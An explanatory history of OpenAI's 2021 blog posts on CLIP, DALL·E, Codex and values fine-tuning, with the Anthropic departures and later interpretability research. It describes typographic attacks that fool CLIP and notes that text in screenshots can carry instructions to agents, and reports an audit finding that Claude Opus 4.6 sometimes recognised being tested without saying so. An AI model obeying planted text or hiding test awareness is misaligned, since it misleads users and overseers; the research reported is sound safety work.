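# OpenAI's blog in 2021: CLIP, DALL·E, Codex and WebGPT

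## OpenAI in 2021: the staff who left, the business and the list of posts

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In March 2019 its leaders set up OpenAI LP, a company that the non-profit controlled and that could offer outside investors a capped profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. From the beginning OpenAI publicised its research on its website's blog, which later also carried news of competitions, appointments, partnerships and, from June 2020, a product for sale.

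OpenAI published 18 posts on its blog in 2021. The best known introduced CLIP, which matches images with text; DALL·E, which makes pictures from written descriptions; Codex, which writes computer code; and WebGPT, which answers questions after searching the web. All of them came out in the twelve months after a group of senior staff left to start a rival company, Anthropic. One view is that the blog shows OpenAI turning from research to products just as those people left.

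### GPT-3 and the methods built on it

Most of the year's work started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in May 2020. A language model takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a unit from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Although it made things up, GPT-3 was attractive because it could often do a task without further training when a user described the task in plain English or supplied a few worked examples.

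OpenAI kept the parameters to itself and sold access through an API (application programming interface), which opened on 11 June 2020. A developer's program sends a prompt to OpenAI's servers and receives text back, and the developer pays according to the amount of text. OpenAI (2020) called this its first commercial product and described it as a safe way to reach the models. The arrangement let the company turn away customers and cut off abuse. It also meant that nearly everyone who wanted GPT-3 had to become a customer. The exception was Microsoft, which licensed the technology in September 2020. Until November 2021, new developers had to join a waiting list.

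Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It slightly changes the parameters learned in the original training, so that text like the new examples becomes more probable. For example, training on a few hundred customer-service replies can move the model towards their tone and format at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

Some qualities are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, and for these OpenAI used learning from human feedback. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score outputs in line with those choices. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y on prompt x. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, training lowers the quantity

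−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred output has much the higher score. The language model then writes fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Researchers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and if they optimise too hard against it they get outputs that score well and read badly.

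Best-of-n selection is a cheaper way to use a scoring model because it doesn't require retraining the language model. The language model produces n outputs, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 20% and ten attempts, that chance is about 89%. The scoring model still has to pick out a right attempt from the wrong ones, and each answer takes roughly n times as much computing.

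### The departures

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Amodei had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the direction of research with Sutskever. OpenAI said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". It did not mention a quarrel, and Altman, the chief executive, said he looked forward to working with them.

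In the same post, OpenAI gave Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the API, a new role overseeing research, product and partnerships. Murati said the company would use its models to improve existing products and create new ones, and would learn about safe deployment by doing so. It would also keep publishing research independent of its immediate product goals. This is probably the best contemporary statement of OpenAI's plans for 2021, which openly included selling products.

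Anthropic made its first public announcement five months later, on 28 May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). It had raised $124 million in a Series A, an early investment round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Dario Amodei was chief executive and his sister Daniela was president. The company described its purpose as research into large AI systems that people can steer, interpret and rely on. It expected to focus on research "in the immediate term" and deploy systems afterwards. When it announced its next round, of $580 million, it said it had been founded at the beginning of 2021.

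AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least nine OpenAI employees left besides the two Amodeis. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, lists only five co-founders besides the Amodeis. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), named the five as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

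### The reasons, as the founders tell them now

The founders' later explanations are much less friendly than OpenAI's post. The usual explanation, which the Associated Press repeated in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (ABC News, 2026), is that the seven wanted a company that more clearly put safety first. Dario Amodei has tended to talk about trust. In a June 2026 interview reported by Business Today (2026), he saw no point in arguing with people he didn't trust and who had a different vision. In another interview, covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he denied that technical disagreements were the cause. He had led the GPT-3 project, but other leaders made the decisions on governance, safety studies and releases, and he no longer believed that they were sincere.

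In a 2026 report that To Vima republished, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal described years of fights at OpenAI over credit, promotion and whether Brockman could join the language-model project. By March 2020 Altman was asking the executives to write reviews of one another. When Altman tried late that year to persuade Amodei to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman.

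Kevin Roose's account of the split, in The Atlantic of September 2026, also covers the API. According to 龙's summary in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei disliked the decision to commercialise OpenAI, which had promised research free from the need to earn a return. During the private test of GPT-3, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers, received one, and later claimed to have found a longer one. OpenAI disputes other parts of the story. Five people told Roose of a 2017 plan to auction rights to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) among governments. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling such a system to any country.

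None of these sources is neutral. OpenAI wrote its post while trying to part on good terms, and Amodei heads a competitor that has made distrust of OpenAI part of its brand. The most useful evidence is a memo that, according to To Vima, Amodei wrote in the last weeks before leaving OpenAI. It divided AI companies into "market" companies, which do good by building and selling products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the technology's dangers. Amodei put OpenAI in the first group and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. That fits OpenAI's remark about "less product development", so the two sides agreed on this point at the time. But the disagreement was about the balance between the two, and Anthropic's balance later shifted toward the market. It released its chatbot Claude in March 2023, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026,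 closing that day at a price that valued the company at $1.75 trillion.

### Old names on new papers

Research takes months to write up, so people who had left OpenAI continued to appear as authors on its 2021 publications. The CLIP paper lists Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who both moved to Anthropic, among its twelve authors. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) credits Olah with shaping the article, mentoring the team and writing the part on neurons that respond to regions of the world. It also thanks both Amodeis and Tom Brown. Two months later, Anthropic listed the same research among its team's earlier achievements.

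The Codex paper of July 2021 is the clearest example. Its long author list includes Dario Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Nicholas Joseph, who were all at Anthropic by then, with a note that they had done the work while at OpenAI. Four people at the supposedly less commercial company had therefore contributed to the research behind a commercial product.

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 and was an author of the book-summary paper that September. He founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, rather than joining Anthropic. People often group his departure with those of the staff who started Anthropic because he left in the same weeks and had worked with Dario Amodei on learning from human feedback in 2017.

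### Counting the posts

The Wayback Machine, a public web archive, copied OpenAI's blog index on 25 November 2022, and a mirror of that copy preserves the posts' titles, dates and tags. Many posts have more than one tag, so each is counted only once here. Any post tagged "API" counts as API. Of the rest, those tagged "Research" count as research, and any remaining posts tagged "Announcements" count as other announcements.

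| Date in 2021 | Post | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | CLIP: Connecting Text and Images | Research |
| 5 January | DALL·E: Creating Images from Text | Research |
| 25 January | Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 Nodes | Research |
| 4 March | Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks | Research |
| 25 March | GPT-3 Powers the Next Generation of Apps | API |
| 3 May | Will Hurd Joins OpenAI's Board of Directors | Other announcement |
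| 10 May | OpenAI Scholars 2021: Final Projects | Event |
| 26 May | OpenAI Startup Fund | Other announcement |
| 10 June | Improving Language Model Behavior by Training on a Curated Dataset | Research |
| 28 July | Introducing Triton | Research |
| 10 August | OpenAI Codex | API |
| 8 September | Helen Toner Joins OpenAI's Board of Directors | Other announcement |
| 23 September | Summarizing Books with Human Feedback | Research |
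| 29 October | Solving Math Word Problems | Research |
| 18 November | OpenAI's API Now Available with No Waitlist | API |
| 30 November | OpenAI Residency | Other announcement |
| 14 December | Customizing GPT-3 for Your Application | API |
| 16 December | WebGPT | Research |

The list has 18 posts: nine on research, four on the API, four other announcements and one event. Nine appeared in each half of the year, with one API post in the first half and three in the second.

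OpenAI also announced the Startup Fund, backed by Microsoft and others, to invest $100 million in young companies that used AI. This was a business announcement, although nothing was on sale. The Residency was a paid route into AI research for people from other fields. Hurd and Toner joined the board. Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas and CIA officer, left it in 2023. Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2021) presented her appointment as a sign of its dedication to safe deployment, and Brockman praised her thinking about long-term risks. In November 2023 she was one of the four directors who removed Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

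The same rule gives these figures for the neighbouring years:

| Year | Posts | Research | API | Other announcements | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 7 (54%) | 1 (8%) | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 18 | 9 (50%) | 4 (22%) | 4 | 1 |
| 2022, to 25 November | 24 | 11 (46%) | 4 (17%) | 7 | 2 |

By tag, the API's share of posts nearly tripled in 2021 and fell in 2022. The fall is an artefact of tagging, because OpenAI began selling DALL·E directly to the public in 2022 and tagged most of that news only as "Announcements". Adding the three posts that opened DALL·E to more users or gave it a new feature brings the product posts of 2022 to seven of 24. Adding the licence to Microsoft, for consistency, brings those of 2020 to two of 13. On this looser count, the share rises from 15% in 2020 to 22% in 2021 and 29% in 2022, even though the 2022 count ends five days before ChatGPT's release.

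The trend is weak. If the four API posts of 2021 had fallen at random among the eighteen places, three or more would have landed in the second half about 29% of the time. Relabelling a single post would also change the count. OpenAI filed Codex under the API although a substantial research paper stood behind it, and if Codex is counted as research, the second half of the year has two API posts out of nine. The research column also includes two pieces of engineering, an account of running a very large computing cluster (Kubernetes) and a programming language for graphics chips (Triton).

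The index also leaves out research that never had a post. OpenAI's website now dates TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, to 8 September 2021, the day of Toner's appointment, but only the appointment is in the index. The GPT-3 research is also missing. The blog's first entry about GPT-3, on 11 June 2020, offered the model for sale.

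## CLIP, DALL·E and the neurons found inside CLIP

OpenAI's first two posts of 2021, both dated 5 January, introduced DALL·E, which made pictures from captions, and CLIP, which picked which of those pictures to show. Neither system was for sale. On 4 March, OpenAI published a study of CLIP's internal workings, which also revealed an easy way to mislead the model.

### How CLIP matches pictures with text

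Before CLIP, most image classifiers learned from pictures that people had labelled by hand. ImageNet, the best-known collection, needed more than 25,000 workers to sort 14 million images into 22,000 categories, according to OpenAI's *CLIP*. A typical model trained on 1,000 of those categories could not recognise anything else until someone built a new dataset and trained the model further. For CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), OpenAI instead collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet.

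CLIP has two neural networks called encoders. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. CLIP compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders so that an image's vector moves towards the vector of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch.

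Suppose a batch contains three pairs. The encoders give nine similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bus" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Photo of the bus | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The correct pairs lie on the diagonal. The training program first multiplies every number by a scale factor (10 here; CLIP learns this factor during training), so the dog photo's row becomes 4, 1 and 0. It then turns each row into probabilities by raising e to the power of each number and dividing by the row's total. The right text gets a probability of 94% for the dog photo, 79% for the bus and 67% for the soup. The loss for each photo is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so the three losses are 0.07, 0.24 and 0.41, with a mean of 0.24.

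The program repeats the calculation down the columns, to measure how well each text picks out its photo. The probabilities are 84%, 79% and 84%, and the mean loss is 0.19. The average of the two means, about 0.22, is the loss for the batch. Guessing at random would give 1.10. For N pairs, with sᵢⱼ as the scaled similarity of image i and text j, the full expression is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ].

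This is the symmetric cross-entropy loss. In the example, training would most strongly push the soup photo away from the text about the dog.

CLIP's real batches held 32,768 pairs, which gave more than a billion similarities. A batch that large will include several dogs on beaches, so the encoders have to capture finer differences to tell them apart. OpenAI had first tried training a model to produce the text from the image, but in small and medium-sized experiments the contrastive method was 4 to 10 times more efficient. This is probably because many different captions suit the same picture, and a model that has to predict the exact words uses much of its training to learn incidental wording. Using a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, made training a further three times as efficient. The best model still took two weeks to train on 256 graphics processors.

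### Classification without labelled examples

CLIP can sort pictures into categories chosen after its training. To separate dogs from cats, a user runs "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" through the text encoder and keeps the two vectors, which serve as the classifier. For each new picture, the software finds which of the two is more similar to the image's vector. If the scaled similarities are 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 88%. Adding a fox category takes one more line of text. This is zero-shot classification, in which the model does a task from a description, without training examples for it.

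In 2016 Ang Li and colleagues at Facebook reached 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet with an earlier form of the idea. CLIP reached about 76%, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier from 2015, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. OpenAI also tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets, with tasks that included reading text, recognising actions in videos and working out where a photo was taken.

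Ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose a lot of accuracy on sketches, cartoons or oddly posed photos of the same objects. CLIP narrowed this robustness gap by up to 75%. OpenAI suspected that ordinary models score well partly by picking up the peculiarities of a benchmark. To test this, researchers kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and fitted a simple classifier on top of it to ImageNet's labelled examples. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but on seven other datasets chosen to measure robustness, the fitted classifier did no better on average than the zero-shot one.

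So that gain was specific to ImageNet, as the hypothesis predicted. But the test doesn't show that zero-shot use made CLIP robust. The cause may instead be its training data, which covered a far wider range of pictures, probably including many sketches and cartoons. One of CLIP's failures points towards this explanation. It read printed text fairly well but correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old and easy test on which people score 99.75%. OpenAI attributed this to poor generalisation to images that CLIP's training data didn't cover.

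CLIP was barely better than random guessing at counting objects or judging how close the nearest car was. It also struggled to tell apart car models, aircraft variants and flower species. Rewording a label could change the result, so users sometimes had to find good wording by trial and error.

Letting users choose the labels created a risk. OpenAI gave CLIP photos of faces and a list of labels that mixed racial categories with a few offensive terms, such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32.3% of people aged 0 to 20 in one of the offensive categories. When the researchers added the label "child", without changing the model, the figure fell to about 8.7%. The classifier has to pick something from the list, so whoever writes the list shares responsibility for the errors. OpenAI also warned about surveillance. CLIP could identify a celebrity from 100 candidates 59.2% of the time, and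 from 1,000 candidates 43.3%, which was worse than existing commercial systems, but it needed no special training.

Newer models still use CLIP's method. OpenCLIP, an open-source version trained on the same 15 million images as one of OpenAI's test models, got 32.7% on ImageNet against OpenAI's 31.3%, according to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms. Google's SigLIP replaced the competition between texts with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair of image and text, which makes large batches easier to handle. Its successor SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, both from 2025, reach about 85% on ImageNet zero-shot. Many chat models also use encoders of this family to process images. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, uses SigLIP.

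### DALL·E and its 512 attempts

OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) describes the system as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that produces images. Because a language model works on tokens, the researchers had to turn images into tokens. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image contains 196,608 numbers, far too many for the model to handle one by one. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore first trained a separate network, a discrete variational autoencoder, to compress each image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens and rebuild the image from the grid. Each of the 1,024 tokens has one of 8,192 possible values and represents roughly an 8 by 8 pixel patch.

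They then froze the compressor and trained the main model on 250 million pairs of images and text from the internet. The model received up to 256 text tokens, followed by the 1,024 image tokens, and learned to predict each token from those before it. They gave the image tokens seven eighths of the weight in the loss because the pictures mattered more.

To draw "an armchair in the shape of an avocado", the software converts the caption into text tokens. The model then adds image tokens one at a time, as GPT-3 does with text, until the grid is full. The compressor's second half turns the grid into pixels. The process runs 512 times, and CLIP scores each picture against the caption. The software keeps the best 32, a method called best-of-n selection.

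OpenAI stated this clearly and said that nobody had picked the pictures by hand, except for thumbnails and a few standalone images. Visitors to the page still saw only the top sixteenth of DALL·E's output. If just 1% of attempts suited a caption, a set of 512 would have a 99% chance of including at least one good picture, and would include about five on average. A success rate of about 6% would be enough to fill a panel of 32 with good pictures. The pictures are therefore good evidence of what DALL·E could produce, but not of what a user would get from a single try. The paper shows, though, that most of the benefit of drawing more samples came early, with diminishing returns after 32.

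Ramesh and colleagues also asked people to compare DALL·E's pictures with those of DF-GAN, an earlier generator, using captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Five people looked at each pair, and the majority found DALL·E's picture more realistic 90% of the time and closer to the caption 93% of the time. Each DALL·E picture was the best of 512 as ranked by CLIP, so these figures measure DALL·E and CLIP together. On FID, an automatic measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, DALL·E came within two points of the best earlier system on MS-COCO but trailed by nearly 40 on a dataset of bird species. The compression also removed fine detail such as fur, thin lines and lettering on shops. When the researchers slightly blurred every system's pictures and the real photographs, DALL·E moved into first place on MS-COCO.

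DALL·E made revealing mistakes on captions with several objects. For "a hedgehog wearing a red hat, yellow gloves, blue shirt, and green pants", it has to match four colours to four items of clothing. According to OpenAI, the success rate fell sharply as objects were added, and rewording a caption without changing its meaning often produced no correct pictures. Given a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, DALL·E sometimes put both animals in sweaters or drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. Selecting images with CLIP couldn't be relied on to remove these errors, because CLIP itself was weak at counting and at other tasks that depend on how a scene is put together.

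DALL·E also had abilities that the researchers hadn't expected. When they gave it the top part of an image, showing a cat, and asked for the same cat as a sketch below, it could draw a similar one, though not reliably. It had not been specifically trained to do this.

OpenAI promised to study how such models would affect jobs, how biased their output was and what longer-term ethical problems they raised. It kept the promise best on bias. In the risk report that accompanied DALL·E 2 in April 2022, OpenAI found that the prompt "lawyer" mostly produced images of white men and "nurse" mostly produced images of women. In a later post, it explained how filtering violent and sexual images out of the training data had made some imbalances worse. On jobs, OpenAI mentioned in the risk report that designers, photographers and artists might lose work, but did not estimate how many. Its best-known economic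 study, in 2023, was about language models.

DALL·E 2 replaced the original within 15 months. It started from CLIP's vectors and made the picture with a diffusion model, which begins with random noise and removes it step by step. Many researchers kept generating images from tokens. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, traces their work through systems with compressors that produced sharper images to MaskGIT, which stopped generating tokens in strict left-to-right order. OpenAI returned to the older approach in March 2025, when it gave ChatGPT an image generator built into GPT-4o that, like the first DALL·E, produces a picture piece by piece. OpenAI said the new generator could keep track of 10 to 20 objects and their attributes, so it should have little trouble with a prompt like the one about the hedgehog's outfit.

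### The Spider-Man neuron and the iPod label

A neuron in a neural network combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, and passes that on. The March study used two methods to investigate what individual neurons in CLIP respond to. In feature visualisation, the researchers start from an arbitrary image and repeatedly change its pixels to raise a chosen neuron's activation. In the second method, which uses dataset examples, they run a large collection of pictures through the model and look at those that activate the neuron most.

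Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. A neuron whose top examples are all beach photos might respond to sand, sea or bright light, and an optimised image can help show which. But optimised images are often strange and hard to interpret, unlike real photographs.

The most famous neuron in CLIP responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found it among the dataset examples, according to the credits Goh and colleagues published. The researchers compared it with a human brain cell, found by neuroscientists in 2005, that fired for photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name. Most neurons in the version of CLIP that Goh's team studied were easy to interpret, and some represented regions of the world, emotions or styles of art.

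But not every concept had a neuron. CLIP could often tell that a photo was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, yet the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They also couldn't explain the ability as a combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that the information was stored as a direction, a pattern spread over many neurons. Someone inspecting a model for dangerous knowledge therefore can't rule it out just because they find no neuron for it.

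Other neurons had prejudiced associations. A neuron for the Middle East was also associated with terrorism, and one for immigration responded to Latin America. Another fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, as in earlier scandals over photo-tagging software. OpenAI called such associations unacceptable and expected them to persist in systems built on CLIP, even after further training.

The study's most practical finding was that written words could fool CLIP, because of the way it combines words and pictures. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and suggested attacking it with text. Chelsea Voss confirmed that this worked. In the best-known example, the team stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple. CLIP had recognised the bare apple as a Granny Smith, but with the label on, it gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%.

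Contrastive training explains this mistake. Pictures on the internet often contain words from their captions, on signs, packets and book covers, so an encoder that reads those words matches more pictures to the right captions. The written word therefore pushes the image's vector in much the same direction as the object would. When CLIP compares that vector with the text "iPod", the handwriting can affect the result more than the fruit does. In another test, dollar signs scattered over a picture of a dog activated a neuron for finance, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI called these typographic attacks. They needed only pen and paper, whereas earlier attacks on image classifiers required an attacker to compute a special pattern.

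Typographic attacks still work to some extent. In 2025 Westerhoff and colleagues published SCAM, a set of 1,162 photographs of objects next to misleading words. The words greatly reduced the accuracy of many CLIP-like models. They also affected chat models that use such encoders, though less so when the language model was large. These attacks matter more now because AI agents work from screenshots, and text in an image can contain instructions as well as false labels.

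OpenAI published the parameters of two smaller versions of CLIP in January 2021 and two more in March, when it was "still determining if and how" to release the large ones. It released the largest in January and April 2022. OpenAI was much more open with CLIP than it had been with GPT-3, and the releases allowed other researchers to look for further faults. For DALL·E, it released only the image compressor, not the main model.

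### From neurons to directions, and partly back

Over the next few years, research focused more on concepts represented by combinations of neurons, as San Francisco seemed to be in CLIP, than on concepts with their own neuron, such as Spider-Man. Such a combination is called a direction, and it assigns a weight to each neuron in a layer. If the neurons' activations are a₁, a₂ and so on, the strength of the concept is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … A single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. Because directions can overlap slightly, a network could in theory represent far more concepts than it has neurons, an idea known as superposition. Superposition would also explain why many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. By 2023 many researchers had stopped interpreting individual neurons directly and were training a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate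 the overlapping concepts first.

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2021 study, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too soon. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, the image model that had supplied the standard examples of tangled neurons. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from China, about 90% of the neuron responses had one main job and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

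Cammarata traces the explanation to a little-noticed part of the 2021 paper. A neuron may start by responding to one pattern and come to respond to related ones as well, so that a neuron for "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Someone who sees only the end result may think the neuron mixes unrelated things. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman took a particular interest in this work while OpenAI was discussing buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

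Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have a clear meaning, it doesn't follow that every concept, such as San Francisco, has a neuron. This is a problem for auditors, who usually start with a concept. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to models whose designs are secret.

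Two of the largest interpretability teams have become less interested in a complete explanation of either kind. Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team at Anthropic, which Olah left OpenAI to help found, followed a year later. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team had moved from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss a problem. Another is the need to investigate real misconduct by AI systems, including attacks on other people's computers.

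Anthropic's newer tools don't require anyone to name a neuron. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. But training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to check their findings by other methods. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

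## The values dataset, Codex and GitHub Copilot: research tied to the API

On 25 March 2021, nine months after the API opened, OpenAI announced that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3. Together they produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). The customers included Algolia, which used GPT-3 to search news archives, and Viable, which used it to summarise complaints from other companies' customers.

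OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live. Developers had to add safeguards, such as limiting how fast users could send requests or having a person check the output. OpenAI also watched for misuse, tested some applications by attacking them, and ran a filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. It had set the filter to be cautious, so the filter often flagged harmless text.

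OpenAI ended the API's waiting list on 18 November, a change it credited to better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could start experimenting immediately, but still needed a review before launch. OpenAI prohibited nine kinds of content, including harassment, political campaigning, spam and malware. It banned adult material because its system couldn't reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones, and it expected to relax some of the rules as its filters improved.

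From 14 December, customers could fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data with a single command. OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) reports that Keeper Tax, which finds tax deductions for freelancers, raised its accuracy from 85% to 93%, and that Viable raised its accuracy from 66% to 90%. These figures come from customer success stories, without details of the tests. The announcement added no new safety conditions, though the existing rules presumably covered customised models too. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins allowing customers to fine-tune GPT-3*, one early user, the peer-support service Koko, had fine-tuned a model to reflect a rise in eating disorders.

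OpenAI pointed customers to research published in June that had begun with a customer, to show that fewer than 100 examples could make a difference.

### Eighty answers about values

According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), a customer wanted GPT-3 to behave respectfully. Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison turned this request into a general method they called PALMS. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* describes how they first chose eight sensitive categories and wrote down how the model should respond in each. On health, for instance, it should not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatment. On politics, it should be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law are at stake.

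They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten targeted categories where GPT-3 had done badly. A professional writer wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers, and the resulting model wrote no better than its examples and seemed more biased.

The researchers fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on this values-targeted dataset. They compared the fine-tuned models with the original models, called base models, and with control models fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They used the controls to check whether any well-written text would have had the same effect.

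For the test, each model answered 40 new questions three times. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The average ratings for the largest model were as follows:

| Category | Base model | Values-targeted model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Physical and mental health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
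| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The mean rose from 2.88 to 3.92. When asked how to treat cancer, the base model recommended a diet and disparaged oncologists, while the fine-tuned model recommended seeing a doctor. The fine-tuned model could still give bad answers. When a question described a teacher's sexual abuse of a child, its answer identified the abuse and suggested telling the police, but also told the child to be "very grateful" to have a choice.

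Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set, so the model had learned more than a few stock replies. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that it was drawing on similar text from GPT-3's original training. This would explain how just 80 answers could have such a broad effect, since they only had to bring out behaviour the model could already produce. The fine-tuning did little harm to other abilities. On 12 of 18 tests, mostly of arithmetic and language, the two largest models scored within one percentage point of each other.

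The effect grew with model size. Human ratings of the values-targeted models rose as the models got larger. On an automatic measure of toxicity, the largest base model had the worst average among the base models, and the largest values-targeted model had the best among the values-targeted models. The control models fell in between. Solaiman and Dennison suggested that as models grew exponentially, the number of examples needed might fall linearly. But they used the same 80 answers for every size, so they hadn't measured how many each needed.

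The dataset was also far smaller than GPT-3's original training data, at about 120 kilobytes compared with 570 gigabytes. OpenAI gave the share as "0.000000211%", which seems to be a mistake, because 0.000000211 is the share as a fraction. The correct percentage is about 0.00002%, or one part in 4.75 million, which is a hundred times larger than the published figure.

### Who chooses the values

The ratings measured agreement with positions that OpenAI had chosen, based largely on American and international human rights law and on "Western social movements for human equality", such as the US civil rights movement. The forum post *OpenAI's bias 'correction' explained* relayed a criticism from the programmer Brian Chau, who accused the method of "value bias". The charge is partly right, because the rule that a model should treat beauty and goodness as subjective takes a side in an old philosophical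 argument, though few people would object to a model that opposes terrorism. Solaiman and Dennison wrote that having no position on injustice "is still a position", so they didn't claim to be neutral.

They answered that the list was only an example, written through one cultural lens, and hoped that other groups would write their own. OpenAI likewise said that its users had to choose the values, within the limits of its charter. These users were the businesses that bought access, and the people who read a chatbot's answers had no say in the choice. OpenAI also left open who should be consulted and who was accountable when a model's answer conflicted with a reader's values.

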